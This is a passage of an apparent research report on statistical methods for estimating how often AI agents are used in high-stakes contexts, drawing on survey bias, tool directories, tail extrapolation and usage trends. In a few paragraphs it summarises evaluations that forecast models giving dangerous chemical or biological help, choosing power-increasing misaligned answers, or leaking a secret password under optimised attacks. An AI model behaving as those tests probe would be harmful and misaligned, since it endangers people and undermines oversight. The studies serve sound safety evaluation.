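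| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The official count may have been wrong too. If it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been between 14 and 20 points. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than ten responses from a simple random sample. The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals were much wider, but they contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

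Much of the difference probably came from who had a chance to take part. The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users. The Census Bureau drew a random sample of households, but only from the 81% for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

Bradley and colleagues also found that the large surveys overstated how fast vaccination rose, because their errors grew as the campaign went on. A provider's figures could likewise overstate the growth of high-stakes use if it grew faster among the provider's customers than elsewhere.

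Small surveys aren't always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. However, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India as in the US. The average error was 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with a median of 2,700.

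Estimates from several sources can also agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German survey estimates with official vaccination rates and found a significant error in 29, of which 24 were too high. If several AI providers serve mainly software developers, their estimates might likewise agree but miss the same high-stakes uses.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the US study, accepts the warning about large, biased datasets. But it argues that Meng's correlation is of limited use for judging surveys, because the correlation leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling and can rise even if the sampling hasn't changed. Bradley and colleagues agree that the correlation can rise without a change in how people respond. They calculate it from the total error, so their figure also includes effects such as question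 wording and isn't strictly a correlation.

The objection also applies to AI logs. If someone obtained a true count of high-stakes calls, the gap between it and a provider's estimate would include the classifier's mistakes. Meng's formula is therefore better for calculating how much error a given amount of selection would cause than for explaining why a particular estimate was wrong.

### Reweighting to known totals

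Survey researchers usually try to repair an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to groups that are too small in it. A provider could do the same with industries if it knew how much each contributes to all agent use. Suppose it has these figures:

| Industry | Share of the provider's calls | Share of all calls | High-stakes frequency at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 50% | 0.05% |
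| Finance | 5% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Other | 15% | 35% | 0.1% |

Without weights, the provider's frequency is 0.085%. With the shares for all calls, it is 0.15%, because finance now counts three times as much.

The reweighted estimate is correct only if calls in each industry are as likely to be high-stakes elsewhere as they are at this provider. Suppose the provider handles 20% of all traffic, and banks use it for office work but run their payment agents on private models. If 3% of finance calls elsewhere are high-stakes, the true overall frequency is about 0.49%, more than three times the reweighted estimate. Weighting by industry can't correct this error, because the provider's finance calls differ from finance calls elsewhere.

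The vaccine surveys had both kinds of problem. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and the share of people without a four-year college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, was nearly 20 percentage points lower in its sample than in the population. The Census survey did weight by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it reached too few people in rural areas or too few supporters of one party. Its weights didn't account for either factor.

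They also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos round using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did in its final weighting step. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered much more than the choice of weights.

Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise. In the industry example, they reduce Kish's effective sample size by 37%. The weighted version of Meng's formula shows that weights help only if they reduce the correlation enough to make up for this loss. With a sample of millions of calls, the loss matters much less than any remaining bias.

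A bigger obstacle is that the totals are mostly unknown. Survey researchers can take the number of people in each age group from a census, but there is no census of agent calls. Business surveys can show how many banks use agents but not how many calls those agents make, so weighting by the number of companies could make an estimate of calls worse.

Researchers sometimes weight a sample to match a known figure for the very thing they want to measure. Since June 2021, the American survey panel AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination rate, so its vaccination figure matches that rate by design. If banks and card companies counted every payment AI agents made, a provider could match its payment figures to that total. But this wouldn't necessarily improve its estimate of how often agents delete databases, just as matching the vaccination rate doesn't guarantee an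 accurate estimate of mask-wearing.

### Limits without any assumption

When nobody knows how the missing traffic differs, one can still calculate the lowest and highest possible overall frequency. Suppose a provider handles 20% of all calls, and 0.1% of its calls are high-stakes. The overall frequency is then at least 0.02% (20% of 0.1%), if no call elsewhere is high-stakes, and at most about 80%, if every call elsewhere is.

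More data from the same provider can't narrow this range, because its width always equals the share of traffic the data leaves out. To get the upper limit below 1%, researchers would need data from more than 99% of all calls.

The lower limit is more informative, particularly for a count. If the provider finds 200 million high-stakes calls in a year, there were at least 200 million worldwide, whatever its market share. Each further provider that publishes a count raises this minimum. However, a classifier that wrongly flags many ordinary calls can push the estimated minimum above the true total.

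Nobody believes that every call outside one provider is high-stakes, so a milder assumption gives a more useful range. Let k be the frequency elsewhere divided by the provider's own frequency. Then

overall frequency = provider's frequency × (s + (1 − s) × k)

If k is between 0.1 and 10, meaning that the frequency in the rest of the traffic is within a factor of ten of the provider's, the overall frequency is between about 0.03% and 0.8%. The upper limit is still about thirty times the lower one, but it is a hundred times lower than before. The exact market share matters less. If it were 10% or 30% instead of 20%, the upper limit would be 0.91% or 0.73%.

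### Is a factor of ten reasonable?

Published studies of different AI products give a rough idea of how much use varies. Stein compared several of them using broad groups of occupations. The next table shows the share of activity in three of these groups.

| Product | Computing and mathematics | Education | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | 6.5% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| ChatGPT | 36.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
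| Claude.ai | 36.0% | 16.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's programming interface | 51.7% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models | 58.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 30.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

The largest share is about nine times the smallest for computing, five times for education and less than twice for science. Some of this variation comes from differences in the studies' methods. Microsoft's study, for example, spread generic activities over many occupations, which makes its distribution flatter. A factor of ten would cover the variation in all three fields.

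But these are broad groups that every product serves. A narrow and dangerous use, such as letting an agent trade with a company's own money, could depend on one product that connects to one provider. The comparison also mixes ordinary chat with agents and excludes privately run models. A factor of ten is therefore plausible for common uses but close to a guess for rare ones.

A provider can use its own customers to test the assumption that the frequency differs by at most a factor of ten between providers. If the frequency varies fiftyfold between its customers' industries or countries, the assumption isn't safe, since another provider might mainly serve the industry with the highest frequency. If it varies only threefold, the assumption is more credible, although the provider's customers may all share something that other providers' customers don't.

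A better test would have several providers apply the same definition and classifier to their own traffic. Suppose that providers with 75% of all calls did so and found an average frequency of 0.1%. Even if the frequency in the remaining quarter could be anywhere from a tenth of that to ten times it, the overall frequency would be between about 0.08% and 0.33%.

Different parts of the missing traffic can have different assumptions. If other providers handle 60% of calls at a frequency within a factor of three of the original 0.1%, and private models handle 20% at a frequency that could differ by a factor of 50, the overall frequency is between 0.04% and 1.2%. Private models account for 1 percentage point of that upper limit, so learning more about them would narrow the range far more than another study of a commercial provider.

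### Counting tools instead of calls

Public directories of agent tools aren't limited to a single provider. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package tools into *MCP servers*, which any compatible agent can use, whichever company made its model.

Stein began with 73,338 possible servers, mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub and a directory called Smithery. He removed duplicates, servers that no user had bookmarked, and entries without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. An AI model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent gather information, reason about it, or change something. People with advanced degrees in machine learning also sorted samples of the tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

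To approximate use, Stein weighted the tools by monthly downloads from two public software libraries. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of these downloads.

Downloads are a weak measure of use. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 19 tools for reading accounts and one for making payments, this method attributes 5% of the server's use to the payment tool, even if agents never call it.

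The method also misses copies that companies keep on their own systems and tools that run on someone else's machine. A programmer whose automated tests reinstall a server every hour could add about 720 downloads a month, while a bank that installs the same server once and uses it all year adds one. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies use routinely.

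Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers: 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads in one library, and 13 servers accounted for 43% in the other. A change in the popularity of a few browser-control tools could therefore cause much of the shift towards action tools, and misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the result.

Stein partly checked the download counts against data from Smithery, which recorded how often people used some servers. Software tools made up about 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads, so other tools' share of use was about twice their share of downloads. Those other tools would include most high-stakes tools outside software.

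Stein counted the payment servers that developers had published, which rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months. The 1,578 were about 8% of all the servers in the study, but many may never have made a payment. Agents can also pay without a payment server, by filling in a checkout page in a browser. The growth rate is uncertain too, because Stein read the description of each older server in October 2025 and didn't track earlier changes. A server that appeared in January 2025 and gained a payment tool in September would count as a payment server from January, which makes the early figures too high and understates the growth.

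*Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, uses a larger collection that has some of the same gaps. It covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven directories in May 2026. That is nearly four times as many tools as Stein had three months earlier, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the two studies searched different places and used different rules for what to keep.

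Cohere had an AI model judge whether each tool could carry out a whole task from an official US list of work tasks, rather than help a person do it. Only 2.6% of the tools could. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no tools. Tools that can't carry out a whole task could still cause harm, since an agent could delete a database as one small step of a longer task.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists. Cohere's collection contains 85% of the 56,053 servers in an earlier one called MCPZoo. If the two were independent samples of all public servers, Cohere's collection would contain about 85% of a total of about 145,000. The true total is probably higher, because both collections are likely to include the most visible servers. The method can't count servers that companies never publish, since neither list could contain them.

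Cohere acknowledges this last gap and suggests that unpublished tools are probably weighted towards back-office work. It argues that its 2.6% is a minimum because its count can only miss tools. That makes the number of tools a minimum, but missing tools also belong in the denominator, so the percentage is a minimum only if unpublished tools are at least as likely as published ones to be able to do a whole task. If there were 300,000 unpublished tools and 1% of them could do a whole task, the overall share would fall to 2.1%.

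Public tools are more useful for early warning than for measuring frequency. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar tool on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions in April and August 2025. Researchers who saw a sudden rise in tools that move money or change access rights would know what to look for in providers' logs, but not how often they would find it.

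The companies that receive agents' requests could measure some of that use directly. A bank or a payment company can see transactions from agents running on any model, including private ones, and Stein suggests tracking the share of all transactions that agents make. Such data would cover only one kind of action, but across providers. The company would also have to recognise agents, which is difficult when an agent uses an ordinary browser and looks like a human customer.

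## Extrapolating to contexts too rare to appear in the sample

Even if every provider shared its logs, researchers could label only a sample of them, and the most dangerous contexts may be too rare to appear in it. Researchers can scale up a frequency they observed by simple multiplication, and they can use basic probability theory to put an upper limit on the frequency of a context they never saw. To predict the frequency of contexts more extreme than any in the sample, they have to assume how the unobserved data are distributed.

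### Scaling up an observed frequency

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of sampled Claude.ai conversations. They calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with an assumed 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The same method gives about 300,000 conversations a day in which the user is severely vulnerable.

Random error changes the first figure by only a few thousand either way, but the figure also depends on several premises that a larger sample wouldn't test:

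- The volume is realistic. Sharma and colleagues call 100 million conservative because ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. One conversation per user per week would come to about 114 million a day, so the number is plausible for the largest chatbot, but it isn't a count of anyone's traffic.
- The other chatbot has the same frequency as Claude.ai. The rating depends partly on how the AI replies, and about 60% of the sampled conversations were with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Topics matter too. If all the severe cases came from the 60% of conversations that weren't about software, a chatbot with only 10% software use would have about 114,000 a day.
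- The week of December 12 to 19, 2025 was typical.
- The classifier's labels are correct, although the validation was too small to rule out many false positives.

The unit is still the conversation. If the people affected have four such conversations a day each, 76,000 conversations involve 19,000 people.

### Limits on something that never appeared

If a million randomly drawn tool calls include no cases of a given kind, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 3,000 such cases a day at a volume of a billion calls a day, or more than a million a year. This upper limit is three times the daily volume divided by the sample size, so lowering it to one case a day would take a sample of three billion calls.

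Sometimes researchers need a single estimate instead of an upper limit. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a rule that gives an infinite penalty for predicting zero if a case then occurs. They therefore used *Jeffreys smoothing*, which adds half a case to the count and one unit to the sample size. If a sample of a million calls contains no cases, this gives about 0.5 per million, or 500 cases a day at a billion calls a day. Laplace's older rule adds one case and two units, which gives about 1,000 a day. Researchers can't tell from the data which estimate is better, so the upper limit is safer to report.

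The limit applies to a kind of context that researchers specified before they searched the sample, but that kind can be broad. If they searched for 100 kinds and found no cases of any, they can treat all 100 as one broad kind, so the limit of 3,000 a day applies to the combined total.

Another approach is to estimate how often each part of a rare context occurs and multiply those frequencies. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a version of this for AI models. If an output is catastrophic only when 20 features are present at once, and each is present 1% of the time, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation assumes the features are independent. At the time of writing, the center's methods hadn't outperformed methods that deliberately sample likely failures.

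Independence between features is a poor assumption for AI use. Suppose 1% of agents can make payments, 1% run unattended, and 1% have no spending limit. Multiplying these rates gives one agent in a million with all three features. But if the same careless companies account for all three, the true share could be as high as 1%, ten thousand times that estimate.

A safer method is to estimate each share among the agents that have the previous features. If a provider's logs record permissions and approvals automatically, it can count the unattended payment agents exactly. Reviewers then check only a sample of those agents for spending limits.

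### Kinds of context that nobody thought to look for

The rule of three doesn't work for kinds of context that nobody specified. The group "all the kinds missing from the sample" has no cases in the sample by definition, so the rule would give the same upper limit whether one kind was missing or a thousand.

*Good–Turing estimation* solves this problem. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

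total frequency of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ sample size

Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 high-stakes calls by what the agent could do.

| How often the kind appeared | Number of kinds | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Many times (such as payments or deleting data) | 4 | 940 |
| Three times | 8 | 24 |
| Twice | 12 | 24 |
| Once | 12 | 12 |

An estimated 1.2% of high-stakes calls (12 ÷ 1,000) are of kinds the reviewers haven't seen. If we set aside one of the 1,000 calls at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 999 is exactly 12 in 1,000, because 12 of the calls are the only examples of their kinds. The next call from the same traffic has almost the same chance of being of a kind missing from the sample.

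With so few rare kinds, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, half the estimate. If agents make 100,000 high-stakes calls a day, roughly 1,200 would be of unseen kinds, but the number could plausibly be from almost none to 2,400. Those calls probably belong to several kinds, since any single kind that made up more than 0.3% of calls would probably have appeared in the sample.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the calls. If they put all 12 single cases into one "other" category, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would drop to zero. Repeated calls can also make the estimate too low. An agent that does something new 50 times in one session creates a kind with 50 calls, although only one customer has done it. Counting customers instead of calls avoids this.

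Published data usually can't be used for this calculation, because privacy rules remove uses that only one customer has. A provider would have to do the calculation internally, before removing those uses. The result would also not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds of use are.

### Extending the tail of a measured quantity

Engineers often need to know how likely a flood higher than any on record is. They use *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in a dataset. It could apply to AI use if researchers had a number for each context, such as how much money an agent could spend without approval.

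Let X be that amount, and choose a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amounts by which X exceeds u come closer and closer to one family of shapes as u rises, whatever the rest of the data look like. This is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the *shape parameter* ξ sets how quickly large values become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail exponent α of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, X has a maximum.

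Researchers estimate ξ and β from the values above u and then calculate how often much larger values would occur. Suppose 1% of sessions put more than $1,000 at risk, and β is $1,000. The table shows how many sessions in a billion would exceed three larger amounts.

| Shape ξ | Over $10,000 | Over $100,000 | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 220,000 | 950 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 330,000 | 3,900 | 40 |
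| 0.6 | 450,000 | 10,800 | 230 |

Raising ξ from 0.4 to 0.6 doubles the first column but multiplies the last by about 75. With 1,000 values above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.5, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, because the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. Errors in β partly offset errors in ξ, but the estimate for the last column would still range from about 6 to 250.

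That range assumes that the formula is already accurate at $1,000. A higher threshold makes this more likely but leaves fewer values to fit.

Ahn and colleagues are sceptical of extreme value methods for moderately rare events. They found that even when data follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, a widely used way of fitting that distribution needs more observations than counting to reach the same accuracy, unless the event's probability is below about one in a million. Researchers commonly use these methods for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where Ahn and colleagues suggest that counting may be the most reliable option.

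Stronger assumptions greatly reduce the data needed. If all the values, not just the largest, follow an ordinary Pareto distribution with a known minimum, Ahn and colleagues' formula implies that about 150,000 observations are enough to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%. Counting would take 480 million. But the saving comes entirely from the assumption, and a sample of 150,000 would probably contain no one-in-a-million case to check it against.

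### Forecasts of a model's worst responses

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast how AI models behave when they receive far more queries than a developer can test. A model's reply varies from one attempt to the next, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. A query with a probability of 1% can look safe when someone tries it once, so the probabilities are informative even if a test produces no failures.

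Their *Gumbel-tail method* converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. Extending the line gives, for example, the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed. This in effect assumes that ξ is zero on the new scale, so the researchers only have to estimate a line.

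For example, suppose one query in 100 has a score above −1.5 (a probability of 1.1%), and one in 1,000 has a score above −1 (6.6%). The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 100,000 is forecast to have a score above 0 (37%). A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably not have seen a probability close to that.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking how to make or use it. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared most of the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that increased its own power.

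The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries, not just the ten worst. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
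| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that led to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Of these, the share of queries above a set probability is the closest to a frequency of contexts. Gumbel-tail forecasts of this share were typically wrong by a factor of about six, and log-normal forecasts by a factor of about 4,500. The log-normal forecasts did so badly because ordinary queries determine the shape of the fit, and a small error in fitting those queries becomes enormous in the far tail.

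Even the better method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically wrong by a factor of 50. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

### Later tests

The evaluation and deployment queries in that study came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

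One forecast, chosen to illustrate a large error, used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others. It was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large as the first.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast: that the tail stays straight on the chosen scale up to deployment size, and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They built a test in which the second assumption usually fails. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. The 44 evaluation prompts usually included no attacks, while the 891 deployment prompts usually included at least one. The fitted line then described only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low.

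Their theory also predicts that when the tail is straight, the standard way of placing the ten points makes forecasts slightly too high on average. That fits Jones and colleagues' results, in which most errors were overestimates. The method can therefore overestimate slightly for a uniform set of queries and still forecast far too low when the sample lacks a rare kind of query.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It estimates the probability of any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific sentence as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues used a deliberately unsafe version of the model to produce harmful replies more often, then corrected for the change. With estimates for 30% of a set of queries, they could reliably predict the worst-case risk in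 the other 70%.

This is a weak test of extrapolation, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The 7,725 queries also came from only 309 requests, each worded 25 ways. Because the queries were split at random, nearly every request in the second group had a rewording in the first, which was therefore unlikely to be missing any kind of request.

### From a model's behaviour to contexts

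Jones and colleagues forecast how a model responds to queries. To apply their method to the contexts in which people use AI, researchers would need a number for each context that measures how close it comes to the extreme they care about. For queries, that number is the elicitation probability, which anyone with access to the model can check by running the query again. A company's decision to connect an agent to its bank account happens once and has no comparable probability.

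Extrapolation also requires the extreme contexts to be larger versions of the moderate ones, which is doubtful when company policy sets the stakes. If most companies cap their agents' payments at $10,000, the tail will decline smoothly up to that amount and then drop almost to nothing. The few agents above the cap may belong to investment firms with no cap, and we can't estimate how many such firms exist from the payments of ordinary companies. This is the same problem as the missing attacks in the password test, and it is more likely when a sample leaves out more of the world's AI use.

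The largest values must also come from different customers. If one customer ran the ten sessions with the most money at risk, a line fitted to them would describe that customer's habits. If the data have a very heavy tail, estimates of the tail's shape improve only slowly as the sample grows.

Researchers who study models can often avoid extrapolation, because they can make rare outcomes common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) steered a small story-writing model towards unusually hard-to-read text and then calculated how often it would write such text normally. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that make a model produce extremely long responses. The search started with random prompts, kept those with the longest responses, generated variations of them,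 and repeated these steps. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach responses so long that only about one random prompt in a million would produce them.

Both techniques rely on generating new cases at will, which nobody can do with real companies. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities hold only for the artificial prompts they generate and are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

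### Scores without a natural scale

The main objection to extrapolating the tail of high-stakes contexts is that the available numbers are scores from 1 to 10 assigned by an AI model. No call can score above 10, so there are no higher scores to predict, and the distances between scores have no fixed meaning.

Suppose again that each additional point on the risk scale makes calls three times rarer, and the goal is to estimate how common calls are that could do a thousand times as much harm as a given call. If each point stands for ten times as much harm, those calls are three points higher and 27 times rarer than the given call. If each point stands for twice as much harm, they are about ten points higher and 57,000 times rarer. The ranking of calls and the distribution of scores are the same in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which is right.

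The best reply is to use quantities with units, such as running time, the money an agent can spend, or the number of records it can delete. A thousand times as much money means the same thing in every log, so different providers can combine their figures.

Even when a quantity has been measured, extrapolating to rare values requires choosing a curve. The log-normal curve fitted to OpenAI workers' daily agent running times has a median of 2.5 hours and a 99th percentile of 71 hours. It implies that one worker in 64,000 exceeds 1,000 hours a day, the equivalent of about 42 agents working around the clock. A Pareto tail that starts at 71 hours with an exponent of 1.6 implies one in 6,900. Both curves are plausible, but their estimates differ by a factor of about nine.

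Each measured quantity also captures only part of what makes a context high-stakes. An agent can run for a long time harmlessly, and the number of dollars it controls doesn't indicate whether someone reviews its payments. A provider may not know the amount, because the customer's bank sets the limit. Where a bank or payment company can supply it, money at risk is probably a better choice than running time, since it measures potential harm directly.

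A provider also doesn't have to sample automatic records. It can count every session that exceeds a given running time, and has to extrapolate only to running times longer than any in its logs. It can first test the method by fitting a curve to a random 0.1% of sessions and comparing the forecast with the other 99.9%. If that forecast is off by a factor of 50, forecasts beyond the logged range will probably be even less accurate.

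## Estimating frequency while usage is changing

Every estimate describes the months its sample came from. Agent use is growing fast, and people who start using agents this year may use them differently from those who started last year, so a frequency that was right when researchers measured it may be wrong now. The frequency of high-stakes use can also fall while the number of high-stakes uses rises, because total use is growing.

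### A falling share and a rising count

Suppose a provider's early users often give agents wide permissions, while most people who join in 2026 are cautious.

| | Sessions in January | High-stakes | Sessions in June | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined before 2026 | 800,000 | 8,000 (1.0%) | 1,000,000 | 12,000 (1.2%) |
| Joined in 2026 | 200,000 | 200 (0.1%) | 3,000,000 | 3,000 (0.1%) |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 8,200 (0.82%) | 4,000,000 | 15,000 (0.375%) |

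A random session in June is less than half as likely to be high-stakes as one in January. But June has 83% more high-stakes sessions, each an occasion on which an agent could do serious harm. The number of high-stakes sessions rises whenever total sessions grow by a larger factor than the frequency falls. Here, total sessions quadrupled while the frequency fell by a factor of about 2.2.

### Splitting the change into two parts

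The overall frequency fell even though neither group became more cautious. A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 separates the two things that happened. Let wₖ be group k's share of all sessions and fₖ the frequency of high-stakes sessions within that group. Then

change in frequency = Σ (change in wₖ) × (average fₖ) + Σ (average wₖ) × (change in fₖ)

Each average is the midpoint of the January and June values. The first sum is the effect of a different mix of users, and the second is the effect of changes within groups.

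The earlier users' share of sessions fell from 80% to 25%, and the newcomers' share rose from 20% to 75%. The mix part is therefore −0.55 × 1.1% + 0.55 × 0.1% = −0.55 percentage points. Only the earlier users' frequency changed, so the within-group part is 0.525 × 0.2% = +0.105 points. The two parts sum to −0.445 points, the fall from 0.82% to 0.375%.

The size of each part depends on the weights. The within-group part would be +0.16 points with January's shares instead of the averages, and +0.05 with June's. Kitagawa also proposed a version with a third term for the interaction between the two changes. With January as the baseline, the mix part is −0.495 points, the within-group part is +0.16 and the interaction is −0.11.

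Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* that the method needs only each group's share and rate, which helps when privacy rules protect individual records. An AI provider could publish those numbers without releasing any logs.

The accuracy of the split depends on how the groups are defined. The example groups people by when they joined, so nobody changes group. If the provider grouped them by experience instead, January's cautious newcomers would move into the experienced group by June and lower its frequency, even if no individual's behavior had changed. The formula would count this as a change within the group.

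### Claude Code's longest turns

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows how hard it is to explain a real trend. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

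These figures are turn lengths, and the frequency of long turns can change by a different factor. Calculating that factor requires knowing how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives a rough guide from other Claude Code data, in which the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94. If the tail follows a Pareto distribution, those two figures imply a tail exponent of about 1.85. A rise in the 99.9th percentile from 25 to 45 minutes would then mean that turns of over 45 minutes became about three times as common, going from 0.034% of turns to 0.1%.

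The later decline could have come entirely from new users. Anthropic gives a figure of about 42 minutes, which is probably the level after the decline. If new users made 12% of all turns and none of their turns were long, the 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to 42 without any change among existing users. If new users made half of all turns, it would fall to about 31 minutes. If the total number of turns doubled along with the number of users while the percentile fell to 42 minutes, there would have been about 75% more turns of over 45 minutes than before.

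Anthropic also suggests that usage may have declined because people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. It attributes the earlier rise, tentatively, to heavy users coming to trust the tool, people attempting more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product. It doubts that better models were the whole cause, because the rise was smooth and didn't jump when a new model came out. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may take weeks to switch models or to learn what a new one can do.

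Different data would test each explanation:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Newcomers diluted the long turns | The same percentile for people who joined before October |
| Holiday projects ended | Turn lengths by type of project, and the same weeks a year later |
| Users trusted Claude more | Turn lengths for the same person on tasks of similar difficulty |
| Tasks became more ambitious | Difficulty ratings from one classifier for both periods |
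| Models improved | Old and new models in the same week, with users assigned at random |
| The software became faster or slower | Actions per turn as well as minutes |

Partial evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, a more stable group than its customers. Their average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, and newcomers are a less likely explanation for that drop. The newsletter Latent Space reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. If so, something besides the larger user base was affecting the figures, because the new users hadn't left.

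Jellyfish Research found that the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, it went above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The people who try a new model first may also give it their longest tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

### Following the same people

A *panel* measures the same users repeatedly, so changes in how people use a system can be separated from changes in who uses it. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that they could follow most people from their first conversation. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

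Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this shift came from new users who arrived with different habits, rather than from people learning to use the chatbot for harder things. Individuals changed very little over their own histories, and the changes across the whole population were about three times as large. Heavy users also behaved differently from light users from early on.

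These were chatbot conversations from 2024, and people may change more when they use agents. An average can also hide individuals who change in opposite directions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any trend measured across a whole user base, including the rise in eight-hour requests to Codex and the higher rate of auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users.

Panels also measure change more precisely than separate samples do. Suppose 5% of users have a high-stakes deployment, and a provider samples 10,000 users in January and a separate 10,000 in June. The margin of error for the change is about 0.6 percentage points. If the provider instead samples the same 10,000 users both times, and the correlation between their January and June status is 0.8, the margin is about 0.27 points. Separate samples would have to be five times as large to match that precision.

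However, a panel that never adds anyone goes out of date. In the opening example, people who joined in 2026 ran three-quarters of June's sessions, and a panel recruited in December would contain none of them. Providers can solve this by adding a random sample of new users every month. They also need to track people who leave, because the frequency will rise if cautious users stop using agents.

### A trend in who gives feedback

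Some samples contain only what users chose to send in. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, but they also wanted to look at the previous year. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

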